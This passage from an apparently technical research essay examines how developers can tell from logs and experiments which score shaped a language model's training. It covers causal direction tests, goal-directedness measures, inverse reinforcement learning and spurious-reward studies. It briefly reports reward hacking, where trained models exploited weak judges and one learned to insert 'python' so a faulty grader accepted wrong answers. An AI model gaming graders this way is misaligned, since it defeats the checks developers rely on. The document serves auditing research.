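Other runs have no penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with a default penalty weight of 0, one of which also used weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, models trained with a judge that did not reason before grading learned to exploit it, as measured by a stronger judge. For scores between 0 and 1, even a weight of 0.1 is a weak penalty. At the optimum for S = B², it would give a C of about +0.63.

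With no penalty, the exponential formula no longer determines the outcome. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the policy then collapses to the valid strategies that had the highest probability before training. The lengths that remain would depend on what the model tended to do before training as well as on the grader. If they all fell within a narrow band, almost any smooth curve would be nearly straight across it. After rescaling, C would be close to zero, and the inferred direction could depend on small irregularities.

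### Why additive-noise tests can survive

Additive-noise methods don't directly compare the distribution of lengths with the grader's curve. They check whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause, and training can leave that independence intact. Suppose that before training S = f(B) + N, where N is the contribution of everything else about the answer, such as its accuracy and tone, and is independent of length. The factor that training applies is then

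exp(S/β) = exp(f(B)/β) · exp(N/β)

One part depends only on length, B, and the other only on N. Training makes high-scoring lengths and high values of N more common, but B and N remain independent. The model from length to score still fits, with the same curve f. If N is instead random error by the grader, training can't favour answers with errors that happen to raise their scores, so the distribution of N doesn't change.

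This result depends on the exponential form. In the earlier example, B and N are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the developer trains the model to imitate only its answers with a score of at least 1, three combinations of B and N are left. When B is 0, N must be 1, but when B is 1, N can be 0 or 1. The noise now depends on length, so the additive model no longer fits in the true direction. Training methods that copy a model's best answers could have this effect, and so could any run whose result is far from the exponential optimum.

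Hoyer and colleagues argue that both directions almost never fit, but their argument assumes that the function, the noise and the distribution of the cause are unrelated. After training, the log-density of length includes the term f(B)/β, so the analyst can no longer rely on that argument. Nothing in the formula obviously pushes the distributions towards the known exceptions, where both directions fit, but anyone using the test on a trained model should check for them directly.

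Heavy training can also leave too little variation in length for the test to work. With S = B² + N, the standard deviation of length's contribution to the score falls from 0.30 before training to 0.11 at β = 0.1. If N is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, training raises its average but leaves its spread unchanged, so the noise goes from about the same size as length's contribution to nearly three times as large. In Kap and colleagues' simulations with a linear relationship, a uniformly distributed cause and Gaussian noise, the test was no longer reliable at that ratio.

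## Measuring how well behaviour fits each candidate score

Direction tests can fail on a trained model because training has shaped its behaviour to suit the score. An analyst can instead treat how well the behaviour fits a score as evidence of that shaping, regardless of the result of a direction test. If the training score S predicts the model's answers much better than the monitoring score M does, S is more likely to be driving them.

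### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues built a measure of fit called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. MEG measures how much more accurately we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

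For a single choice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give each option a utility, a number for how well it serves the candidate goal.
2. Build a family of model policies that choose each option with probability proportional to exp(k·utility). A larger k means a stricter pursuit of the goal.
3. Find the k that best predicts the system's actual choices, measured by their average log probability.
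4. Subtract the average log probability that a uniform guess would give.

The exponential form gives the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. Reward training would also produce this policy at its optimum if the reference policy were uniform, with k equal to 1/β.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change MEG, because a k ten times smaller gives the same predictions.

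When an episode has many steps, the model policy also takes later utility into account. The algorithm adjusts k until the model policy earns the same average utility as the real one. An analyst who has no particular goal to test can use a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the best possible fit.

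MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff. In one experiment, they took optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the utility function found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

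With a larger goal, the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts it better than the actual reward does. The other experiment mixed random moves into a policy. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. But at 10%, a utility function found by search scored 26.1, more than ten times as high, probably because random moves include disastrous ones, to which the exponential model assigns very low probability. Searching a reward log for the best-fitting goal could therefore turn up one that nobody had trained on.

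### What the measure needs

To use MEG, the analyst has to choose the candidate goal and the variables it concerns, and she must be able to run other policies and see what they achieve, so a log alone is not enough. Testing other policies is fairly easy for a chatbot if she still has the grader, because she can score answers the model did not give. It would be much harder for an agent that works on live systems.

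The choice of variables can make a MEG score meaningless. For example, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

A poor fit may also reflect a lack of ability. To account for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first measure a model's skill at each part of a task, then rate its performance on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (full use of those skills). Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1. When asked to build the tallest tower from blocks of unknown height, for example, models often took too few measurements. Similarly, S could have driven training and still fit a reward log badly because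 the model couldn't write the answers that score highest on S.

### Comparing the model before and after training

MEG compares a policy with a uniform guess, but a language model has strong habits before reward training begins. A better baseline for a reward log is the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the exp(S/β) optimum to recover the reward from the two policies:

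S(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the points for those answers should lie on a straight line when the log ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability is plotted against S.

The following example is an invented illustration, not a published result. A model gives three kinds of answer to one prompt, and the developer trains it on S with β = 0.5:

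| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.6 |

The log ratio rises by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. S rises by 0.5 each time, so the points lie on a line. M rises by 1 and then falls by 0.4, so no line fits. The best model based on M, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(k·M), predicts trained probabilities of 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22. Compared with predicting no change, it raises the average log probability by 0.09, while the model based on S raises it by 0.32. If the developer estimated the probabilities by sorting 1,000 answers from each model, each log ratio would have a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to see the difference between S and M.

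This comparison needs data from before training as well as after. Suppose training had been lighter, with β = 2. The trained probabilities would be 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and the model would still give its lowest-scoring answer most often. The log ratio would rise by 0.25 at each step, in line with S, but anyone who looked only at the trained model might conclude that it avoids high scores.

Another problem here is that MEG counts avoiding a goal as much as pursuing it. In the example with β = 0.5, MEG for S is already 0.069 before training, when the model favours low-scoring answers, and 0.094 after training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the value negative when a policy does worse than chance.

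### Scores that fit equally well

If M is always twice S plus three, both scores fit the log ratio perfectly, and more data will not separate them. The same is true if M differs from S by an amount that depends only on the prompt, such as a bonus for hard questions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ in this way have the same optimal policy.

This is a simple case of a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman's 1964 work on control. If nothing is known about the reward, one that is always zero explains any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. A later result by Ng and colleagues concerns "potential shaping", which adds rewards for reaching certain situations and subtracts them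 afterwards. For example, one grader might give an agent 10 points for finishing a task. Another might also give it 4 points for a working draft, then deduct them when the episode ends. Both graders give every episode the same total, so they lead to the same policy.

Cao and colleagues show how much of the reward remains undetermined when the policy has the exponential form. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so one number per situation is free. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, this is the constant for each prompt in Rafailov and colleagues' result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous situations and actions, and adds that behaviour provides no information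 about the reward in cases that never occur.

Cao and colleagues also show that a reward can be identified up to a constant by observing behaviour under it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on the future. A developer with two logged scores has an easier task, because she only needs to choose between S and M. She can compare several answers to the same prompt, which removes the constants, and concentrate on answers that the two scores rank or space differently. If the scores hardly ever differ in these ways, measuring fit can't help her choose.

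Experiments on language models show the same ambiguity. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after training. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. The method paired non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic ones from the earlier model, so the data were already sorted by toxicity, and unsorted logs would probably give worse results. For the smaller model, eight of the recovered rewards performed about equally well, but the scores they gave toxic and non-toxic text were quite different from one reward to the next.

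*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data. A model trained on the first round's estimate produced broken text that merely avoided toxic words. Training on estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. This is encouraging, but the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features, so the narrowing can't rule out other kinds of reward.

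Even an accurate score may not be the right description of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the decision looks at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. If a grader's score depends on the answer only through its length, a model trained on that score will look at least as directed towards length as towards the score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar point about wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. Knowing that fit is still useful to a developer comparing two precisely defined columns.

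### Training that stops short

The straight line in the example depends on training reaching its optimum, which it rarely does. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained models give a higher probability to the answer that people preferred. After an adjustment for length, four open models did so for 53% to 54% of pairs in one dataset. Perfect training from the same starting points would typically have achieved 73% to 98%.

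Incomplete training can bend the line as well as flatten it. Suppose the developer in the example takes one small step of plain gradient ascent on the average score, adjusting each answer's log probability separately and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. This moves common answers more than rare ones, so the log ratio rises about 2.6 times as much from A to B as from B to C. S still fits better than M, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.78, but an analyst who insisted on a straight line would reject both.

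A sensible response is to compare how well the candidates fit, without requiring either to fit perfectly. β can be treated as unknown, since it only changes the slope. The comparison doesn't help if training leaves no trace. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs such a case for direct preference optimization, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The model in the example is too limited to express the preferences, so it stays at its uniform starting point and every log ratio is zero, however large the reward differences are.

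### Fitting by accident

A behaviour can also fit a score that had no part in producing it. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to measures based only on a system's behaviour. A rock that happens to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, so a measure of fit could wrongly classify it as an agent.

Something similar can happen with language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key with no door to open, and collecting it earned nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer could easily have thought the model had a goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a model's internal representations as well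 as its behaviour.

Comparing behaviour before and after training rules out some accidental matches, because the change in behaviour has to fit the score. A habit from before training cancels out of the log ratio. Using more kinds of answer and more prompts makes coincidences less likely. Three answers give only two steps to compare, and many unrelated scores could roughly match those.

More data doesn't help when something else in training pushes behaviour the same way as the score. If the loss function favours long answers, length will grow during training, and the change will fit any grader that scores long answers higher, including a monitor whose scores the developer never used. Kenton and colleagues reply that the rock, unlike an agent, would not adapt to a different pipe. The corresponding test for a reward is to change the score, train again and see whether the behaviour changes to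 match.

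## Changing the reward and observing the result

A developer controls her own graders, prompts and training runs, so she can run experiments to test what a reward does. She can change the length of a finished answer and regrade it, show the model a different score partway through an episode, or alter the score and retrain the model.

### Rewriting a finished answer

Rewriting needs the least compute of these tests because it involves no training. *One Bias After Another* used it on five reward models and a set of school maths questions. For each question, the researchers generated a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in its short and long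 versions, but none of the five did.

An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long, but usually picked the correct answer when it was much longer than the wrong one, so it was responding to length rather than correctness. Several newer models had the opposite bias: they were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

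*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reports a larger test on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was the longer one. The team had GPT-4o-mini change the length of one answer to match the other while keeping its meaning. In 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%), most of these edits reversed the reward model's preference. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary log, because the team picked pairs in which length could have decided the result. Some of the shortened answers may also have lost useful detail, although a classifier checked that each edit preserved the meaning.

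Unintended changes like these can badly distort a rewriting test. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each of these to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered its score by two points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. When it rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, both free of typos, correctly shows that the vowel had no effect.

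This double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the intended change. Edits to length may break the first condition, because a model tends to drop details when it shortens an answer and add some when it lengthens one. The method still correctly found almost no effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to a review's sentiment. On several leading reward models, it found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. *One Bias After Another* rewrote each answer only once, so unintended changes could explain part of its results too.

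Another safeguard is to check the edits directly. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two AI judges score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the intended feature and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Changing the score during an episode

To test whether a model responds to a displayed score, the developer can draw that score at random. If the model then behaves differently after different scores, the quality of its earlier answer can't explain the difference. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, flipping the displayed scores had little effect on how much the model improved.

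*TR-ICRL* (2026) found a clearer effect when it showed reward messages to Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was consistently higher with real messages than with spurious ones, but even spurious messages raised it above the baseline. The paper suggests that this is because the model is usually wrong on hard questions, so a spurious message saying its answer is wrong is often true by chance and leads it to reconsider. The developer therefore needs to test the prompt with true scores, with false scores and with no scores. If she compared only true scores with no scores, she would attribute an improvement to the scores' accuracy when any message might have produced it.

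### Training again with a different score

Retraining a model with a changed score shows whether the score shaped its policy. Researchers can alter the scoring rule, as Lamparth and colleagues did with their length penalties, or replace the reward model. Kim and colleagues replaced a reward model that favoured long answers with one they had corrected using the rewritten pairs, and the average length of the trained model's answers fell from 2,048 to 1,118. However, the same model's answers had averaged 2,061 before any reward training, so training with the original reward model had not lengthened them, even though that reward model favoured long answers.

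Altering the score can also change behaviour drastically. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a faulty grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this grader ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader. It had learned to produce the word "python" instead of solving the problem. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

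Another option is to keep giving scores but break their connection to the answers, by shuffling the real scores or replacing them with coin tosses. These controls differ slightly under GRPO, a widely used training method that generates a group of answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the group has no effect on the weights. Such a group still has no effect after its scores are shuffled, but coin tosses give almost every group a mixture of scores, so the model also trains on questions that would have had no effect with the real scores.

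The last option is to remove the score. If it was the only reward, GRPO makes no reward-driven updates, so the experiment compares training with no training. Removing the score is more informative when it is one of several parts of the reward and the others can stay in place.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with increasingly uninformative rewards. Each answer received a reward of 1 or 0, and only the rule for assigning it changed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on the MATH-500 test. The model solved 49.4% of the problems before training.

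| Reward | An answer scores 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

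Rewarding the model by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The model improved by a similar amount when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, but it didn't change when the chance was zero.

The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo2 models made large gains only with correct rewards and changed little with spurious ones. Llama models also gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

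Much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 61% of the problems when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

To check that code was helping, Shao and colleagues forced each model to begin with a sentence saying that it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for one of the Llama models. They also trained with a reward for the word "python", which raised the share of Qwen's answers with code above 99% within 20 steps. The random-reward run shows that most of this increase could have happened without a reward for "python", though more slowly. A developer who saw only the run with the "python" reward could easily credit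 the whole increase to the content of the reward.

### Why did random rewards work?

Because GRPO compares each score with the group's average, random rewards raise the probability of every answer as often as they lower it. If most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, most of the penalised answers would be too, so that alone doesn't explain the result.

One explanation is clipping, a limit on how far each update can go. In a typical setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches this limit at 0.06, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Random updates could therefore strengthen common behaviours more than rare ones. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They left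 the exact mechanism open in their original paper, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute the gains to clipping.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. In its runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping off. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because random changes tend to cancel out over many updates, while a small bias in one direction can build up. Both teams found training without clipping unstable, so a few runs can't settle the disagreement.

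Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their opening words, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of memorised answers inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model got better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Adjusting particular neurons in the middle layers could strengthen or weaken Qwen's apparent use of memorised answers.

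Memorisation probably accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation would also help explain this result. But Yan and colleagues found a small improvement even on a test they consider free of leaked problems. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its solutions better.

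Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to their training problems. A stronger version of Llama, trained to imitate a reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed at about step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when trained on harder problems. A smaller Qwen maths model, which may also have seen the MATH-500 test, failed to make similar gains, so memorisation doesn't seem to be enough to produce them. However, Chen and colleagues say the models behind the stronger Llama also show signs of having seen the test.

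Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They calculate that if c of the G answers in a group are correct, assigning rewards by coin toss destroys an average of c(G − c)/G units of the useful signal. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct. In every case, the average loss equals all of the useful signal. The formula may explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

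### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with OLMo-2 and newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. The researchers took one checkpoint from the end of general pre-training and another from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more selective data. Each checkpoint produced a set of answers, and the researchers assigned rewards to them at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same rewards for both, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

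| Answers came from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. The number of correct answers that happened to get a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain this difference. The gain must also depend on something about the starting model.

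The best runs make the effect look larger than it typically is. The team proves that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but picking the best run afterwards requires the answer key. The average change is a fairer measure. Across 12 later checkpoints, it ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points with random rewards and exceeded 10 points at only three.

The prompt also affected the result. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Practising the form of a solution seems to have helped, even with no problem to solve.

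These findings rule out memorised test problems as a complete explanation, but memorisation could still matter for Qwen on MATH-500. Clipping might also amplify the habits a model starts with. The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each comes largely from different models and training data.

### How much of an improvement belongs to the reward?

Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Only 7.7 points of the gain therefore depended on the rewards being correct, whereas a comparison of accuracy before and after training would attribute all 29.1 to correct rewards. The other 21.4 points may still have come about differently in the two runs. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose and then declined as it got better at reasoning in words, which did not happen with random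 rewards.

Some of the gain required no training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of irrelevant text raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least outperform the original model with a good prompt before anyone credits the training with improving its reasoning.

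The random rewards were still a cause under the definition by intervention, because setting them all to zero stopped the improvement. They had this effect by making the training algorithm update the weights. The rewards were assigned regardless of whether an answer was correct, so the model can't have learned from them what to improve.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a log. Suppose the training score S is a coin toss and the monitoring score M records whether each answer is correct. As Qwen trains, it writes more code and M rises, while S still averages about 0.5. The change in behaviour would fit M much better than S, so an analyst who compared only the fit might conclude that the developer had trained on M. Training again with a different random reward, or with none, would expose the mistake.

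### Limits of these experiments

Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Retraining a model costs much more, and one run per condition is rarely enough. When Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint eight times with random rewards, accuracy rose from 13.5% to at least 59% in four runs, and the other four did much worse. If each run has a one in two chance of such a jump, a developer who tries only three runs has a one in eight chance of missing it.

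She could save money by experimenting on a small model, but the results may not carry over to a large one. Results differ even between models of similar size. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the grader reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the scores were accurate. A Llama model of about the same size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

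Other details of the training recipe also affect the result. In one study in the survey, randomly reversing scores lowered accuracy by up to 30.7 points, but restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. An experiment therefore measures a reward's effect on one model under one training recipe. A developer who wants to know what shaped her own model should change the reward and keep as much of the rest of the recipe unchanged as she can.

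### A labelled benchmark of AI logs

The labels in existing cause-effect benchmarks come mostly from background knowledge. For AI logs, a developer could establish them by experiment and then check whether direction tests recover them from the two columns alone. The following design is a proposal, with four kinds of log:

| How to make the log | How to check the label | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
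| A grader scores answers of varying length | Change the length and grade again; the score changes | B → S |
| The developer shows the model a randomly drawn score and records the length of its next answer | Compare the answers that follow different scores; their lengths differ | S → B |
| A grader scores only the difficulty of the prompt, which also affects length | Change the length and grade again; the score stays the same | No direction |
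| Coin tosses supply the scores after each answer | Known from the design | No direction |

In an ordinary log the score is the effect, so without the second kind of log a method could get every direction right by always naming the score as the effect. The benchmark should also hide the column names, shuffle their order and round the length column as often as the score column. Otherwise a method could succeed by recognising which column has fewer distinct values.

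In logs with S → B, the effect of a displayed score may be too weak to detect. The developer could then instruct the model to write more after a low score. She could draw the displayed scores from a real grader's log so that their distribution looks ordinary. But because she draws them without regard to how the model responds, these logs satisfy the independence of cause and mechanism by design. This gives the methods favourable conditions, so she should keep the results separate from those for trained models.

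To test the effect of training, researchers could collect several logs for each grader, one from the reference policy and the others from policies trained on the grader's score with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the reference. The correct answer is B → S for every log. If the earlier calculations are right, information-geometric methods should start to give the wrong direction when the score rises ever more steeply with length, and additive-noise methods should stay more accurate. A policy trained on shuffled scores would show whether the errors come from the fit between policy and grader or from reward training in general.

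Labels from rewriting would be less certain than labels from a known formula. The developer should rewrite each answer twice and record an effect only if it is clearly different from zero. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so she would need to set in advance the smallest effect that counts.

The number of separate graders matters more than the number of rows. By a standard calculation, about 50 independent graders would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, at the 5% significance level. Showing with 95% confidence that a method is wrong less than 5% of the time would take at least 59 independent logs, all judged correctly. The same rewritten answers can be used for every grader, so they need to be written only once, but graders built from the same base model or trained on the same human ratings would not count as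 fully independent.

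## What episodes, checkpoints and runs can each show

The rows of a log can each record one episode, one checkpoint or one complete training run. The columns may have the same names in all three cases, but a causal arrow between them means something different in each.

### Episodes from one checkpoint

Suppose a developer ran an error-free direction test on 100,000 episodes from a single checkpoint. If answer length affects both graders' scores, the test would return B → S for the training score and B → M for the monitoring score. Both results would be correct, because each grader scores a finished answer. But they would not help the developer tell which score had trained the model.

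The same would happen with a grader that didn't exist during training, such as one the developer writes today and uses to score last month's answers. If it favoured long answers, a perfect test would again find that length causes the score. S differs from M only because earlier updates used S, and an arrow between length and score within an episode can't show that.

The two results can differ if one grader ignores length, but the difference may be misleading. Suppose S rewards worked examples, which tend to make answers longer. Training on S then lengthens the answers, even though padding a finished answer with filler would not change its S. A perfect test would therefore find no arrow between B and S, only a common cause, the worked examples. If the monitor counts words, the test would find B → M. Anyone who took an arrow as a sign of influence on training would then choose M, even though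 no update used it.

### When the model sees its score

An agent may see its score after each attempt and revise its answer, so that length affects the score and the score affects length. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *On Causal Discovery with Cyclic Additive Noise Models*, extended the additive noise model to such loops:

S = f(B) + N_S and B = g(S) + N_B

Each row represents an equilibrium. The two noise terms stay fixed during an episode while the agent revises and the grader regrades until neither number changes. The loop always settles at a single pair of values if the absolute value of the product of the two slopes never exceeds some limit below 1, because any disturbance then shrinks on each pass.

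The researchers proved that if the noise terms are Gaussian and independent of each other, the joint distribution usually determines whether the model has the arrow B → S, the arrow S → B, both or neither. The exceptions are when all the functions are straight lines, and when a one-way model produces the same joint distribution as a loop in which one function is a straight line and the other satisfies a particular differential equation.

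The straight-line exception can hide effects in both directions. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of length, the agent shortens its answer by 0.5 for each unit of score, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The two effects cancel, so the correlation between length and score is exactly zero. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation means they are independent, and the log looks as if neither affects the other.

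Non-Gaussian noise can help here too. *Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* (Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly when two causal graphs produce the same linear non-Gaussian model, and gives an algorithm for inferring the graph when its loops do not overlap.

An agent that revises its answer three times has probably not reached an equilibrium. A log that saves every attempt in order is more useful, because a score can only affect later attempts. Mooij and colleagues warn that methods based on time order need measurements that are frequent compared with the speed of the feedback loop. Such measurements are often expensive in biology, but software can record every turn.

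Even a correct result would show only that the agent reacts to the displayed score. If the developer displays M while training on S, the loop connects length with M.

### Checkpoints of one run

The columns in a log of checkpoints are usually averages, such as the average length and score of a batch of answers. The updates between one row and the next used S but not M, so the two scores now have different causal roles.

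However, the direction tests described so far assume that the rows are independent draws from a single distribution. Checkpoints break both assumptions, because each one develops from the previous one, which makes neighbouring rows similar, and the distribution shifts as training continues. If average length rises at each of eight checkpoints, anything else that rises every time has a rank correlation of 1 with it, whether that is S, M or the size of the log file.

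Dependence between rows also makes a log much less informative than the same number of independent rows. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated pairs of unrelated series with a million points each. Within each series, values up to about 1,000 points apart were related. The correlation between the two series had a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.001 for independent points. By that measure, the million points were as informative as about 1,900 independent ones. Those series kept returning to the same level. Random walks have no such level, and a standard result is that the correlation between two unrelated ones has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however long they are.

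Time-series methods use the order of the rows. The best known is Granger causality, which Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Thing Leads to Another*. To test whether S Granger-causes length (B), the analyst fits two regressions. One predicts length from its own past values, and the other adds past values of S. S Granger-causes B if the second regression predicts significantly better, even when both include other recorded series such as M.

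This claim about prediction implies a claim about intervention only under further assumptions. The *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023) lists three for the standard test: linear relationships, means and covariances that don't change over time, and no hidden common causes. A training run violates the second assumption. Analysing the changes between rows instead of the values removes a steady drift, but the effect of a score may change too. Butler and colleagues call a system causally stationary if the rule that produces each value from earlier ones stays the same. A random walk is causally stationary even though its variance keeps growing, but a training run may not be, because developers often lower the learning rate, and the same scores then change the weights less.

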